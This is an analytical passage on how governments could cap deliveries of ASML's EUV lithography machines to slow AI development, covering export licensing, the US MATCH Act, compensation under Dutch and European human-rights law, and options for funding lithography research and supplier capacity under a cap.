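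The Dutch government can also require licences for goods that are not on the EU list, on grounds of public security or human rights. It did so in 2023 for ASML's most advanced immersion machines, through the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant. The EU has since taken over part of that national list, according to the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025).

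The Dutch order of 2023 controls goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group that decides by consensus, although CSIS claims that the Netherlands cannot do this. Before the order, the trade minister told parliament that Russia, a member of the group, could block a joint decision, so the Netherlands would also act on its own (the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023).

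A minister could in principle turn licensing into a cap by refusing every application after the 65th machine, but under the current test officials assess each sale separately. They consider the product, the buyer and the destination, and ask whether the export threatens one of three aims: preventing undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding strategic dependence, and keeping Dutch technological leadership. By that test, the 66th machine for a Taiwanese factory is no more dangerous than the 65th, and the third aim is a reason to approve it. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that case-by-case licensing is "not an export ban". A minister who used licensing as a ban would need a new justification, and ASML could challenge the refusals in court.

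Licensing would also leave two gaps. The rules apply only when goods leave the EU's customs territory, so ASML could still supply Intel's factory in Ireland, which uses EUV. The rules also do not limit production. If ASML built and stored the 20 machines that a freeze would block in 2027 and the 45 it would block in 2028, it could ship 65 extra machines, equal to a full year's allowance, when the freeze ended.

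### A new law or a European rule

A Dutch law carrying out a treaty could close both gaps by limiting production or deliveries to any customer. EU law forbids member states to limit the quantity of goods sold to one another, but it allows exceptions for public security. The EU would probably still have to take part, because the dual-use regulation rests on the EU's exclusive power over trade policy (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2021/821*, 2021).

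If the EU set the cap, ASML would find it hard to get compensation from it. In 2008 the European Court of Justice rejected claims by FIAMM, an Italian battery maker. The United States had imposed extra tariffs on FIAMM's products in retaliation for the EU's banana import rules, a dispute in which the company had no part. The court held that EU law did not make the EU liable for losses from lawful legislation. If a Dutch minister applied an EU limit and had no choice over the number, the Dutch state could argue that the EU had caused the loss.

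### American pressure and the MATCH Act

The United States could force a limit on ASML without a Dutch law. The MATCH Act, a bill aimed at China, shows how this could work. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the version introduced in April 2026 would give the US Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate matching controls with the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and add restrictions on five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei.

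The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to its own release, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. An earlier text of the act banned servicing restricted machines outright, while the latest requires ASML to get American permission first. Allies would have eight months to adopt similar controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

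The Dutch government opposes the bill and wants to keep deciding on licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the country refuses to comply, it could face American sanctions, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

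The United States could use the MATCH Act's method to cap EUV deliveries worldwide, though the Act itself would not do so. ASML could hardly avoid such a cap, because its Cymer unit builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and the United States could license only a certain number of light sources for export each year.

If the United States imposed the cap alone, ASML would have little prospect of compensation. The Dutch state would not have caused the loss, and although the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, American courts have usually rejected such claims over trade embargoes. If the Netherlands adopted the same limit to satisfy Washington, however, ASML could bring a claim at home. The Dutch government would therefore save money by letting the United States act alone, though doing so would hurt its standing.

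### Compensation under Dutch law

Dutch authorities sometimes have to pay compensation for damage they cause lawfully. This compensation, called *nadeelcompensatie*, is meant to keep one party from bearing an unusually large share of the cost of a measure that benefits everyone. Article 4:126 of the General Administrative Law Act has set out the test since 2024. The damage must exceed the normal risk of living and doing business, and it must affect the claimant disproportionately compared with others.

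ASML would easily meet the second condition, because it is the only company that makes EUV machines. The first would be harder to meet, because companies have to expect some new regulation, and a maker of strategically important equipment has to expect more than most. For nuisance such as road works, Dutch authorities have often treated a fall of up to about 15% in yearly turnover as normal business risk. A court could choose another figure for a permanent cap on a large exporter, so 15% is only an illustration.

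The next table compares each cap with the 2026 sales estimated earlier. The last column deducts 15% of ASML's total sales (€6.7bn) from the loss and counts 56–71% of the remainder as lost gross profit.

| Cap | Sales lost a year | Share of total sales | Compensation a year after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | none | 0% | none |
| Return to the 2025 rate | €5.0bn | 11% | none |
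| Cut to half the 2026 rate | €7.8bn | 18% | €0.6–0.8bn |
| Full stop | €16.8bn | 38% | €5.7–7.2bn |

Some authorities use the percentage only as a threshold and compensate the whole loss once a claimant passes it. All of ASML's lost gross profit would then count, which is €4.4–5.5bn a year if deliveries were halved and €9.4–11.9bn a year if they stopped. A court would be unlikely to award such sums forever, so it would also have to decide how many years to count.

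The choice of baseline matters most for a freeze. Compared with ASML's plan for 2028, a freeze would remove 17–20% of sales, which exceeds the 15% threshold. ASML could point out that customers had already ordered nearly all the machines planned for 2027. But courts usually start from what a business earned in earlier years, and by that measure a freeze causes no loss.

ASML also could not recover damage that it could reasonably have avoided, or losses on investments it made after the risk became foreseeable. A published government plan would make the risk foreseeable, but an opinion piece in *de Volkskrant* would hardly be enough. ASML started its Eindhoven expansion before any government had proposed a cap, so it could argue that it built in good faith.

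The authority would also deduct any benefit ASML gained from the cap. If scarcity raised prices enough to keep ASML's revenue at its 2026 level, the company would have little left to claim. A government could therefore pay much less compensation by letting ASML keep the extra income from higher prices.

Article 4:126 covers ministers and other administrative bodies but not parliament. ASML could claim compensation under it if a law let the minister set the yearly cap. If parliament wrote the cap into the law, ASML would have to rely on a compensation clause in that law or go to a civil court. Dutch courts may not test acts of parliament against the constitution, but they can set aside an act that conflicts with a treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

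### What the Convention protects

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention protects the "possessions" of people and companies. A court asks whether the claimant has a possession and whether the state has interfered with it. The interference must have a basis in law, serve the general interest and strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. The balance fails if one owner bears an excessive burden. A state that takes property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If the state only restricts how an owner may use property, lack of compensation is one factor among several in deciding whether the balance is fair.

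Future income is usually not a possession until a company has earned it or has an enforceable right to it. In 1997 Britain banned most handguns. It paid for surrendered guns but did not pay dealers for lost business. In 2000 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by one dealer, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd. The company said its business had lost value, but the court regarded this as a claim for future income.

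Under a freeze, ASML would face the same objection to most of its claim. It would keep its factories, patents and machines in stock, and could sell as many EUV machines as in 2026. A cut would reduce its use of existing factories, so a court could more readily find that the cut interfered with ASML's possessions. Under a full stop, ASML could argue that clean rooms and equipment built only for EUV had lost all their value, which is close to having them taken away.

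How much notice ASML received could decide whether it was owed compensation. The Dutch parliament banned mink farming from 2024 in a law that took effect in 2013. A lower court found that farmers deserved more compensation, but an appeal court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2016. The long transition weighed heavily in the state's favour. When Covid outbreaks led the government to end mink farming three years early, it paid the farmers compensation.

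### What Germany paid for its nuclear exit

A 2002 law allotted each German nuclear reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before it had to close. Companies could transfer unused amounts between reactors. Parliament allowed the reactors to run longer in 2010, then reversed itself in 2011 after the Fukushima accident and set fixed closing dates. As a result, RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce all the electricity allotted to them in 2002.

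The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out in 2016 but ordered the government to deal with two kinds of loss. The 2002 amounts deserved protection because they were part of a settlement in which the companies had accepted an end to nuclear power. Companies could also claim for investments made between the extension in late 2010 and its reversal in March 2011, because parliament had encouraged them to rely on the longer lifetimes. They had no right to compensation for the additional electricity that the extension would have allowed.

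After the court found the government's first compensation law inadequate too, the companies settled in 2021 for about €2.43bn. Vattenfall received €1.425bn, RWE €880m, EnBW €80m and E.ON €42.5m. Most of the money compensated RWE and Vattenfall for electricity they could not produce, at about €33 a megawatt-hour, and the rest covered wasted investments. Vattenfall also dropped an international arbitration claim worth several billion euros.

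ASML has no comparable allotment, since no law guarantees it the right to deliver a certain number of machines, but a cap could create one. If an agreement gave ASML permits for 65 machines a year for ten years, and governments halved the number after three, ASML would lose more than 220 promised deliveries and its case would look much more like Vattenfall's. Governments that wanted to keep the option of tightening a cap would have to say so when they issued the permits.

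### Why Dutch courts rejected the coal claims

RWE and Uniper opened new coal-fired power stations in the Netherlands in 2015 and 2016. In 2019 parliament banned the use of coal for electricity from 2030. The companies sued the state, and RWE put its loss at €1.4bn.

The Hague District Court rejected both claims in November 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with the companies' property, but considered the ban a restriction on use because the companies could burn other fuels, such as biomass. They had about ten years to adapt and earn back part of their investment. They should also have foreseen that climate policy might restrict coal when they decided to build. These are first-instance judgments, so a decision on appeal would carry more weight.

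RWE had also started international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty but later withdrew. ASML could not use that treaty because it covers only energy investments.

The state did pay when it gave less notice. Vattenfall received €52.5m for closing its Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, years before other operators had to stop. Parliament also limited coal plants to about a third of their maximum emissions, starting in 2022, and provided for compensation. The government lifted that limit within six months because of the gas crisis.

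ASML's position would be better than RWE's in two respects. Governments have encouraged ASML to expand, whereas power companies had known for years that governments wanted to reduce emissions. A cap announced in 2026 and starting in January 2027 would also leave ASML almost no time to adapt, while the coal ban gave power companies time to do so. However, ASML could use some of its space and staff for immersion machines, which would count against it.

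### Growth, buildings and signed orders

The cases suggest the following prospects for a claim against the Dutch state.

| Loss | Freeze | Cut to half | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth planned for later years | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Sales at the 2026 level | No loss | Moderate under Dutch law | Good under Dutch law |
| New buildings, equipment and parts | Weak, if ASML can use them later or for DUV | Moderate | Good |
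| Signed orders | Weak, if ASML delivers late | Moderate | Good for costs, uncertain for profit |

Signed orders are more certain than a sales forecast, but much of their value is profit that ASML has not yet earned. The €25.5bn of EUV orders that chippub counted at the end of 2025 would have brought in €14–18bn of gross profit at the margins used earlier. That is six to seven times what Germany paid for its nuclear exit. A court might therefore compensate ASML only for the parts and labour it had already paid for.

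ASML would usually owe its customers less than its own losses from the cap. Under Dutch law, a supplier generally does not have to pay damages when an unforeseen government ban prevents delivery, though it has to return any money it has received for the undelivered goods. ASML's contracts may set different terms or fall under another country's law.

### What happened with refused China licences

There seems to be no public record of the Dutch state compensating ASML for the China sales it blocked. The 2023 licensing order lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy and has no compensation clause. The government estimated the one-off cost to companies at €188,000–334,000 and the annual cost at €20,000–54,000, but these figures covered only paperwork, not lost sales.

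On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two types of immersion machine to a small number of Chinese customers. ASML said it expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

ASML would have struggled to prove a large loss, because it could sell the machines elsewhere and its total sales kept growing. A new ban on most DUV sales to China would be harder to absorb. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9bn. The lack of compensation so far is therefore weak evidence about whether ASML would be owed any under a global cap, since it could not sell blocked machines elsewhere.

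### Suppliers and chipmakers

Zeiss and Trumpf would have a weaker claim on the Dutch state than ASML, even if they lost a larger share of their business. A Dutch cap would restrict ASML directly, but it would hurt Zeiss and Trumpf only because ASML would order fewer parts from them. Orders they had hoped for but not yet received would count as future income.

Suppliers' contracts with ASML would protect them better. If ASML had promised to buy a minimum number of mirrors or to pay for cancelled orders, a supplier could claim that money from ASML, which could then try to add it to its own claim for compensation. A small workshop without such a contract might get nothing. A law could correct this by setting up a fund for suppliers, as governments have often done for regions that lose coal mines.

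Chipmakers could recover their advance payments, but would find it hard to claim compensation for chips they never made. They normally do not own machines that ASML has not delivered. Higher chip prices would also increase their earnings from the scanners they already own, and a court could set that gain against their loss.

### Why compensation might not reach research

Any compensation would go to ASML itself, because shareholders usually cannot claim separately for a company's losses. But ASML could pass the money on to them, as it does with most of its profit.

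Hindustan Times points out that sales to China help fund the research that keeps toolmakers ahead. Replacing that income would not necessarily increase research, because ASML could afford its current research budget even if deliveries stopped entirely. Compensation for machines it could not sell in 2027 would also not make a hyper-NA machine more profitable in 2037.

A court would calculate ASML's loss and normally let the company decide how to spend the award. Governments that wanted the money to support new lithography would have to negotiate conditions or fund research separately. If they paid ASML more than its loss, the excess could count as state aid, which generally needs the European Commission's approval.

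## How public or customer money could replace lost sales

Under any cap short of a complete halt to deliveries, roughly €0.6–1.5bn a year would keep a new generation of lithography in development and cover the cost of idle optics factories. A charge of about €9m on each EUV machine would pay for the research if ASML delivered 65 machines a year, and a charge of about €19m would do so at 32 machines a year. Deciding what the money should buy is harder, because better machines add computing capacity and could offset the effect of a cap meant to limit it.

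### How much money would be needed

ASML could afford its current research under every cap, so outside money would not have to cover the whole €4.8bn it is spending in 2026. That money would matter for projects that a permanent cap made unprofitable, most likely hyper-NA. If hyper-NA cost €6bn over ten years, the gap would be €0.6bn a year. A complete halt to EUV deliveries would remove the market for all new EUV machines. ASML does not publish its research spending on EUV alone, so the table uses half of its research budget as an assumed figure.

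The figures for idle factories come from the earlier optics example, in which Zeiss has €20m of fixed costs for every set it can make in a year.

| Permanent cap | Research ASML might drop | Idle costs at Zeiss | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 65 machines | €0.6bn | €0–0.9bn | €0.6–1.5bn |
| Return to 44 | €0.6bn | €0.4bn | €1.0bn |
| Cut to 32 | €0.6bn | €0.7bn | €1.3bn |
| Full stop | €2.4bn | €1.3bn | €3.7bn |

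Under a freeze, Zeiss would have no idle costs if it had built capacity for 65 sets, but would have idle costs of €0.9bn a year if it had already built for 110. Idle costs at Trumpf, VDL and smaller suppliers would add to the total. These costs would fall after a few years as suppliers closed production lines, while the research would need money for the whole decade.

### What existing programmes pay for

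Project Beethoven is the main Dutch programme for ASML's home region. The government announced it in March 2024, after ASML hinted that it might expand abroad. The programme is worth €2.5bn, of which the state pays €1.7bn and the region €0.8bn, according to Tweakers' *Kabinet en regio Eindhoven investeren 2,5 miljard euro om chipsector te behouden*. The money goes to training, housing, transport and the electricity grid. In October 2026 the authorities set aside €740m for transport plans agreed under Beethoven, according to Cursor's *Government allocates 740 million euros to improve Brainport* (2026).

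The government based Beethoven on the assumption that ASML would keep investing in the Netherlands, and said it would adjust its commitment if ASML's plans changed. If a cap led ASML to scale back its new Eindhoven site, the government could reduce this support just as the region lost work. Direct help for suppliers has been much smaller. In September a state investor put €15m into KMWE, an Eindhoven supplier, partly to expand its production in Malaysia (Omroep Brabant, *Overheid investeert 15 miljoen euro in Eindhovense toeleverancier ASML*, 2026).

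The EU Chips Act of 2023 mainly supports chip factories. Companies and governments have committed more than €52bn to production facilities under it, according to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the proposal for its successor. One grant does support lithography. Germany is giving Zeiss €222m for a plant in Oberkochen that will make optics for the next generation of EUV machines, according to the Commission's *Commission approves €288 million German State aid for first-of-a-kind facilities*. That is about 1.5% of the roughly €14.9bn in aid covered by the first 18 decisions of this kind, a total derived from the Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*.

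The EU also co-finances NanoIC, a pilot line at the Belgian research institute imec for chips beyond the 2 nm node. The EU and national and regional governments pay €1.4bn of its cost of about €2.5bn, and companies including ASML pay the rest. New York State committed $1bn in 2023 to a High-NA centre in Albany, part of a $10bn plan with IBM, Micron and others. The US federal government planned another $825m for an EUV centre at the same site. That centre opened in July 2025, but a month later the Commerce Department withdrew the funding of Natcast, the non-profit that ran it.

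| Programme | Size | What it does for lithography |
|---|---|---|
| Project Beethoven | €2.5bn | Makes room for ASML to grow |
| EU-approved aid for chip facilities | €14.9bn | €222m for Zeiss's optics plant |
| imec's pilot line | €2.5bn | Tests chip processes on ASML's machines |
| High-NA centre in Albany | $10bn planned | Gives researchers access to a machine |
| Federal award to xLight | $150m | Develops a new light source |

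Of these programmes, only the awards to Zeiss and xLight go directly to companies developing parts of a lithography machine. The two awards total about €350m, and the Zeiss grant pays for a factory rather than research.

The Netherlands probably gives ASML more through its tax system. ASML's effective tax rate was 17.7% in 2025, against a standard Dutch rate of 25.8%. On a pre-tax profit of €11.4bn, the difference is worth €0.9bn. Much of it comes from the "innovation box", which taxes profits from qualifying research at 9%. But this tax break rewards research that is already profitable, so it would shrink with ASML's profits and do little for a machine that might sell in the late 2030s.

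### Money from the next Chips Act

The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026, and the EU aims to agree on it by the second quarter of 2027. From 2028, the Act's funding would come from a planned European Competitiveness Fund, which would also pay for defence research. Regional governments want a separate chip budget within that fund, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

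Nobody yet knows how large the chip budget will be. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* reports that the Commission has asked for €234.3bn for the whole fund and a European Parliament committee for €264.35bn. Pierre Chastanet, the Commission's head of unit for microelectronics, has warned that "money will be scarcer" than under the first act, Science|Business reports. The often-quoted figure of €120bn includes private investment up to 2035, and Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l’Europe* (2026) says €30bn of that is for an advanced chip factory.

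The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants at least €20bn for chips between 2028 and 2034. Even if the EU agreed to €20bn, that would be less than €3bn a year. Replacing the €1.3bn lost under a cut to 32 machines would use more than two-fifths of one year's funding, and none of the money would be available in 2027, the first year of the caps considered here.

### Research grants and cost-sharing contracts

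With a grant, taxpayers cover part of the cost of a project that ASML would otherwise drop. EU governments normally need the European Commission's approval to give one. In the Zeiss case, the Commission found that the plant was the first of its kind in Europe and that, without the grant, Zeiss would have shrunk, postponed or abandoned the investment there. It also checked that the grant did not exceed the project's funding gap, the shortfall that makes a project unprofitable.

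These tests apply to the project's finances rather than the company's wealth, so even ASML could pass them. Suppose that under a permanent cap ASML expected to sell 60 hyper-NA machines, and that each replaced the sale of another machine and so added only €125m in gross profit. ASML would earn an extra €7.5bn about ten years after spending the €6bn. At the 10% yearly return used earlier, that profit is worth €2.9bn when the spending starts, which leaves a funding gap of about €3.1bn.

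If governments later lifted the cap, each machine could add the full €300m, so the same 60 machines could bring in €18bn. Taxpayers would then have paid half the cost of a very profitable project. Zeiss had to promise Germany a share of any profit above current expectations, and a grant for hyper-NA would need the same promise.

A grant of €3.1bn would exceed most of the EU's limits on state aid. A government may normally pay up to half of a large company's costs for industrial research and a quarter for later development, with supplements for joint projects. Several countries could instead declare hyper-NA an "important project of common European interest", which would allow them to cover the whole funding gap together.

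A cost-sharing contract would release the money in stages, for example when Zeiss delivered a mirror of the required quality. This would protect taxpayers from funding a prototype that never worked. Officials would still not know which research ASML would have paid for anyway, since ASML knows its costs and plans far better than any ministry does.

Grants are slow, too. Germany invited proposals in November 2024, and Zeiss got approval 18 months later. EU reviews of large chip grants can take years, according to news.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren*. Grants also don't create customers. Clubic reports that Intel cancelled its factory in Magdeburg although Germany had promised €9.9bn.

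### Paying suppliers to keep capacity ready

A government, or ASML itself, could pay suppliers to keep equipment and skilled staff they were not using. The EU already does this for vaccine production. In 2023 it signed contracts worth up to €160m a year with manufacturers that keep production lines and trained staff ready for a pandemic.

If Zeiss's sales fell from 65 sets of optics a year to 32, covering its fixed costs on the missing 33 would take €660m a year. A government could pay the full amount in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third, for a total of €1.3bn. This would give Zeiss time to move people to other work without committing the government to support unused factories indefinitely.

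Workers lose skills they don't use, so the contract would have to require Zeiss to make a few extra sets each year. ASML could store these and deliver more machines as soon as the cap ended. Suppliers would have a reason to overstate how much capacity they were keeping ready, though inspectors could count polishing machines and check staff lists. Under a permanent cap, the payments would maintain spare capacity that would never be used.

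The Commission rarely approves aid that only covers running costs. A government would have a better case if it bought readiness as a service, at a price that covered no more than the costs of a well-run supplier. Governments normally find that price through a tender, which doesn't work when only one company can make the product. If ASML paid instead of the government, the state-aid rules would not apply.

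### Money from chipmakers

In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML an average of €276m a year for research, almost half of its research budget at the time. The same share of today's budget would be about €2.2bn a year, far more than hyper-NA would need.

Chipmakers would have no reason to buy ASML shares again, because the company does not need the capital. They might pay for research in return for an earlier or cheaper machine. Under a cap, though, a chipmaker could not be sure of receiving the machine it helped develop, and its rivals would benefit from the same research. Chipmakers would be more willing to pay for upgrades to scanners they already own than for a machine due in the late 2030s.

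ASML could attract more money by delivering machines first to customers who contribute. That would favour TSMC and Samsung over smaller chipmakers, and competition authorities might object because ASML has no rival in EUV.

Giving private contributors free delivery permits could be state aid, even though their contributions are not. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had given companies state aid by giving them free, tradable permits to emit nitrogen oxides.

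### What a permit or levy would have to cost

Governments could auction delivery permits to chipmakers and spend the proceeds on lithography research. The EU uses a similar system for climate policy, where sales of carbon permits finance its Innovation Fund. Alternatively, they could charge ASML a fixed levy on each machine. The amount needed is the same in both cases:

charge per machine = money needed a year / machines delivered a year

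| Purpose | Money needed at 65 machines | Charge per machine | Money needed at 32 machines | Charge per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new generation | €0.6bn | €9m | €0.6bn | €19m |
| New generation and idle optics capacity | €0.6bn | €9m | €1.26bn | €39m |
| ASML's entire 2025 research budget | €4.7bn | €72m | €4.7bn | €147m |

The second row assumes that Zeiss has capacity for exactly 65 sets, so it has no idle costs at 65 machines a year.

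The €19m charge is 8% of a machine's current price. If chipmakers paid all of it, each exposure would cost about €1.60 more, and a wafer with 20 EUV layers would cost about €30 more.

An auction might not raise the full amount, because ASML could raise its price first and take most of the scarcity rent. If chipmakers would pay €300m for each of 65 machines and ASML charged €295m, a permit would be worth only €5m and the auction would raise €325m, just over half of what hyper-NA needs. A minimum permit price of €9m would solve this, because chipmakers would then buy all 65 permits only if ASML charged €291m or less.

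The few chipmakers bidding could agree to keep bids low, or TSMC could outbid memory makers for most of the machines. Revenue from the bids would fall in a chip downturn, when ASML might be most tempted to postpone research.

A levy would give a steadier income and would not reduce deliveries as long as ASML still earned more from each machine than it cost to build. The cap fixes the number of machines, so ASML could not pass the levy on by selling fewer at a higher price. If it was already charging as much as customers would pay, it would have to bear the levy itself.

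In that case the government would take €0.6bn a year from ASML and give it back for research. That could still change what ASML does, because ASML would get the money only if it worked on the next generation. But governments could achieve the same result more simply, without a fund, by requiring ASML to spend €9m of its own money on next-generation research for each machine it delivers.

Neither an auction nor a levy on new machines would raise anything if EUV deliveries stopped completely. A 5% levy on ASML's installed base sales of €12.3bn would raise about €0.6bn, but it would make service and upgrades less profitable.

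Paying ASML from a levy on its machines would be state aid, although collecting the levy would not. If a law reserved the proceeds for ASML, the European Commission would examine the levy and the aid together. EU countries may not tax exports to one another, and only the EU can set duties on exports to the rest of the world. A Dutch levy would therefore have to apply to every machine, including those for Intel in Ireland.

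### When better machines undo the cap

Research into faster machines could cancel much of the effect of a unit cap. ASML raised the speed of its main EUV machine from 160 wafers an hour in the NXE:3600D to 230 in the NXE:3800E, an increase of about 44%. If governments cut deliveries from 65 to 32 and then funded another increase of that size, the 32 machines would add as much capacity as 46 current ones. The funding would therefore shrink the cut in added capacity from about half to less than a third.

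The European Commission's proposal would give the highest priority to a factory for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors, with trial production possible between 2030 and 2033. A companion law would encourage demand for AI chips by supporting new data centres. If the EU joined a cap to slow AI, it would be restricting the supply of AI chips while also subsidising their production and use.

A throughput cap would stop speed improvements from adding capacity, so governments could fund them without weakening the limit. But the cap would not account for finer patterns, and Hyper-NA could fit almost 1.9 times as many transistors onto a wafer as High-NA. Negotiators could lower the allowance with each new node, but they would have to agree each time on how much computing power a wafer provides, which depends on the chip's design as well as the scanner.

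Governments could instead restrict funding to work on energy use or reliability, but either could add capacity. ASML measures energy per wafer exposure, which falls whenever a machine gets faster without drawing more power. Going from about 125 wafers an hour in 2018 to 230 would by itself cut energy per exposure by 46%, most of the 57% reduction that ASML reports. A grant should therefore reward lower power use at a fixed speed.

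Reliability is a poor thing to fund under any cap that does not count exposed wafers. If all 350 machines ran 10% more hours, they would print as many extra wafers as 35 more machines would. Longer-lasting mirrors would be safer to fund, provided that they reduced the need for replacement parts without reducing idle time.

The cheapest option is to accept slower progress and let ASML decide what is worth developing. This fits the purpose of the cap best, but makers of phones, servers and scientific computers would also wait longer for better chips. Governments could reduce the harm by allowing a few new machines at imec and Albany for research only. Engineers would keep their knowledge, but the history of EUV suggests they cannot finish a new generation of machines without years of work in chip factories.

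If a cap lasts two or three years, paying suppliers to stay ready has a clear advantage over research grants, because it preserves the ability to build machines without making them more powerful. Under a permanent cap, public money for hyper-NA would make sense only if governments limited AI computing in another way, such as through controls on AI processors or data centres.

### Who should pay

The Dutch treasury would lose money along with ASML. If a cap halved deliveries, ASML's pre-tax profit would be €4.4–5.5bn lower than in 2026. At its expected tax rate of 17%, it would pay €0.7–0.9bn less tax a year, most of it in the Netherlands. The lost tax is more than hyper-NA would cost. Shareholders around the world would bear the rest of ASML's loss, so compensating the company would do little for Eindhoven or Oberkochen, where Zeiss is based.

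Under current EU practice, the countries that had already lost income would also pay most of the bill for replacing lost sales. Germany's federal and state governments jointly finance grants like the one for KLA, an American maker of measuring equipment, without help from other EU countries. Chips Act 2.0 could change this by letting the Commission invest directly in large cross-border projects (van Gerven, 2026, *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*), but countries outside the EU would still pay nothing.

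If every country benefits from slower AI development, countries could share the cost in the same proportions as the United Nations budget. The United States pays 22% of that budget, China about 20%, and Germany and the Netherlands together about 7%. A cut to 32 machines would require €1.3bn a year, of which the United States would pay about €290m, China €260m, and Germany and the Netherlands together €90m.

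The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, set up such a fund. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150m to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons. But it paid only developing countries, while producers in rich countries, such as DuPont in America, bore their own costs. Other governments could cite this precedent against paying two of Europe's richest countries and one of its most profitable companies.

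An auction or levy would not require such an agreement on national shares. Chipmakers would pass on whatever part of the charge they paid to buyers of phones, servers and AI processors, so countries would contribute according to how many advanced chips they used.

The Netherlands would have the most influence over cost sharing before it agreed to a cap, when it could make a common fund a condition of signing. But its influence would be limited, because the United States could restrict deliveries on its own.
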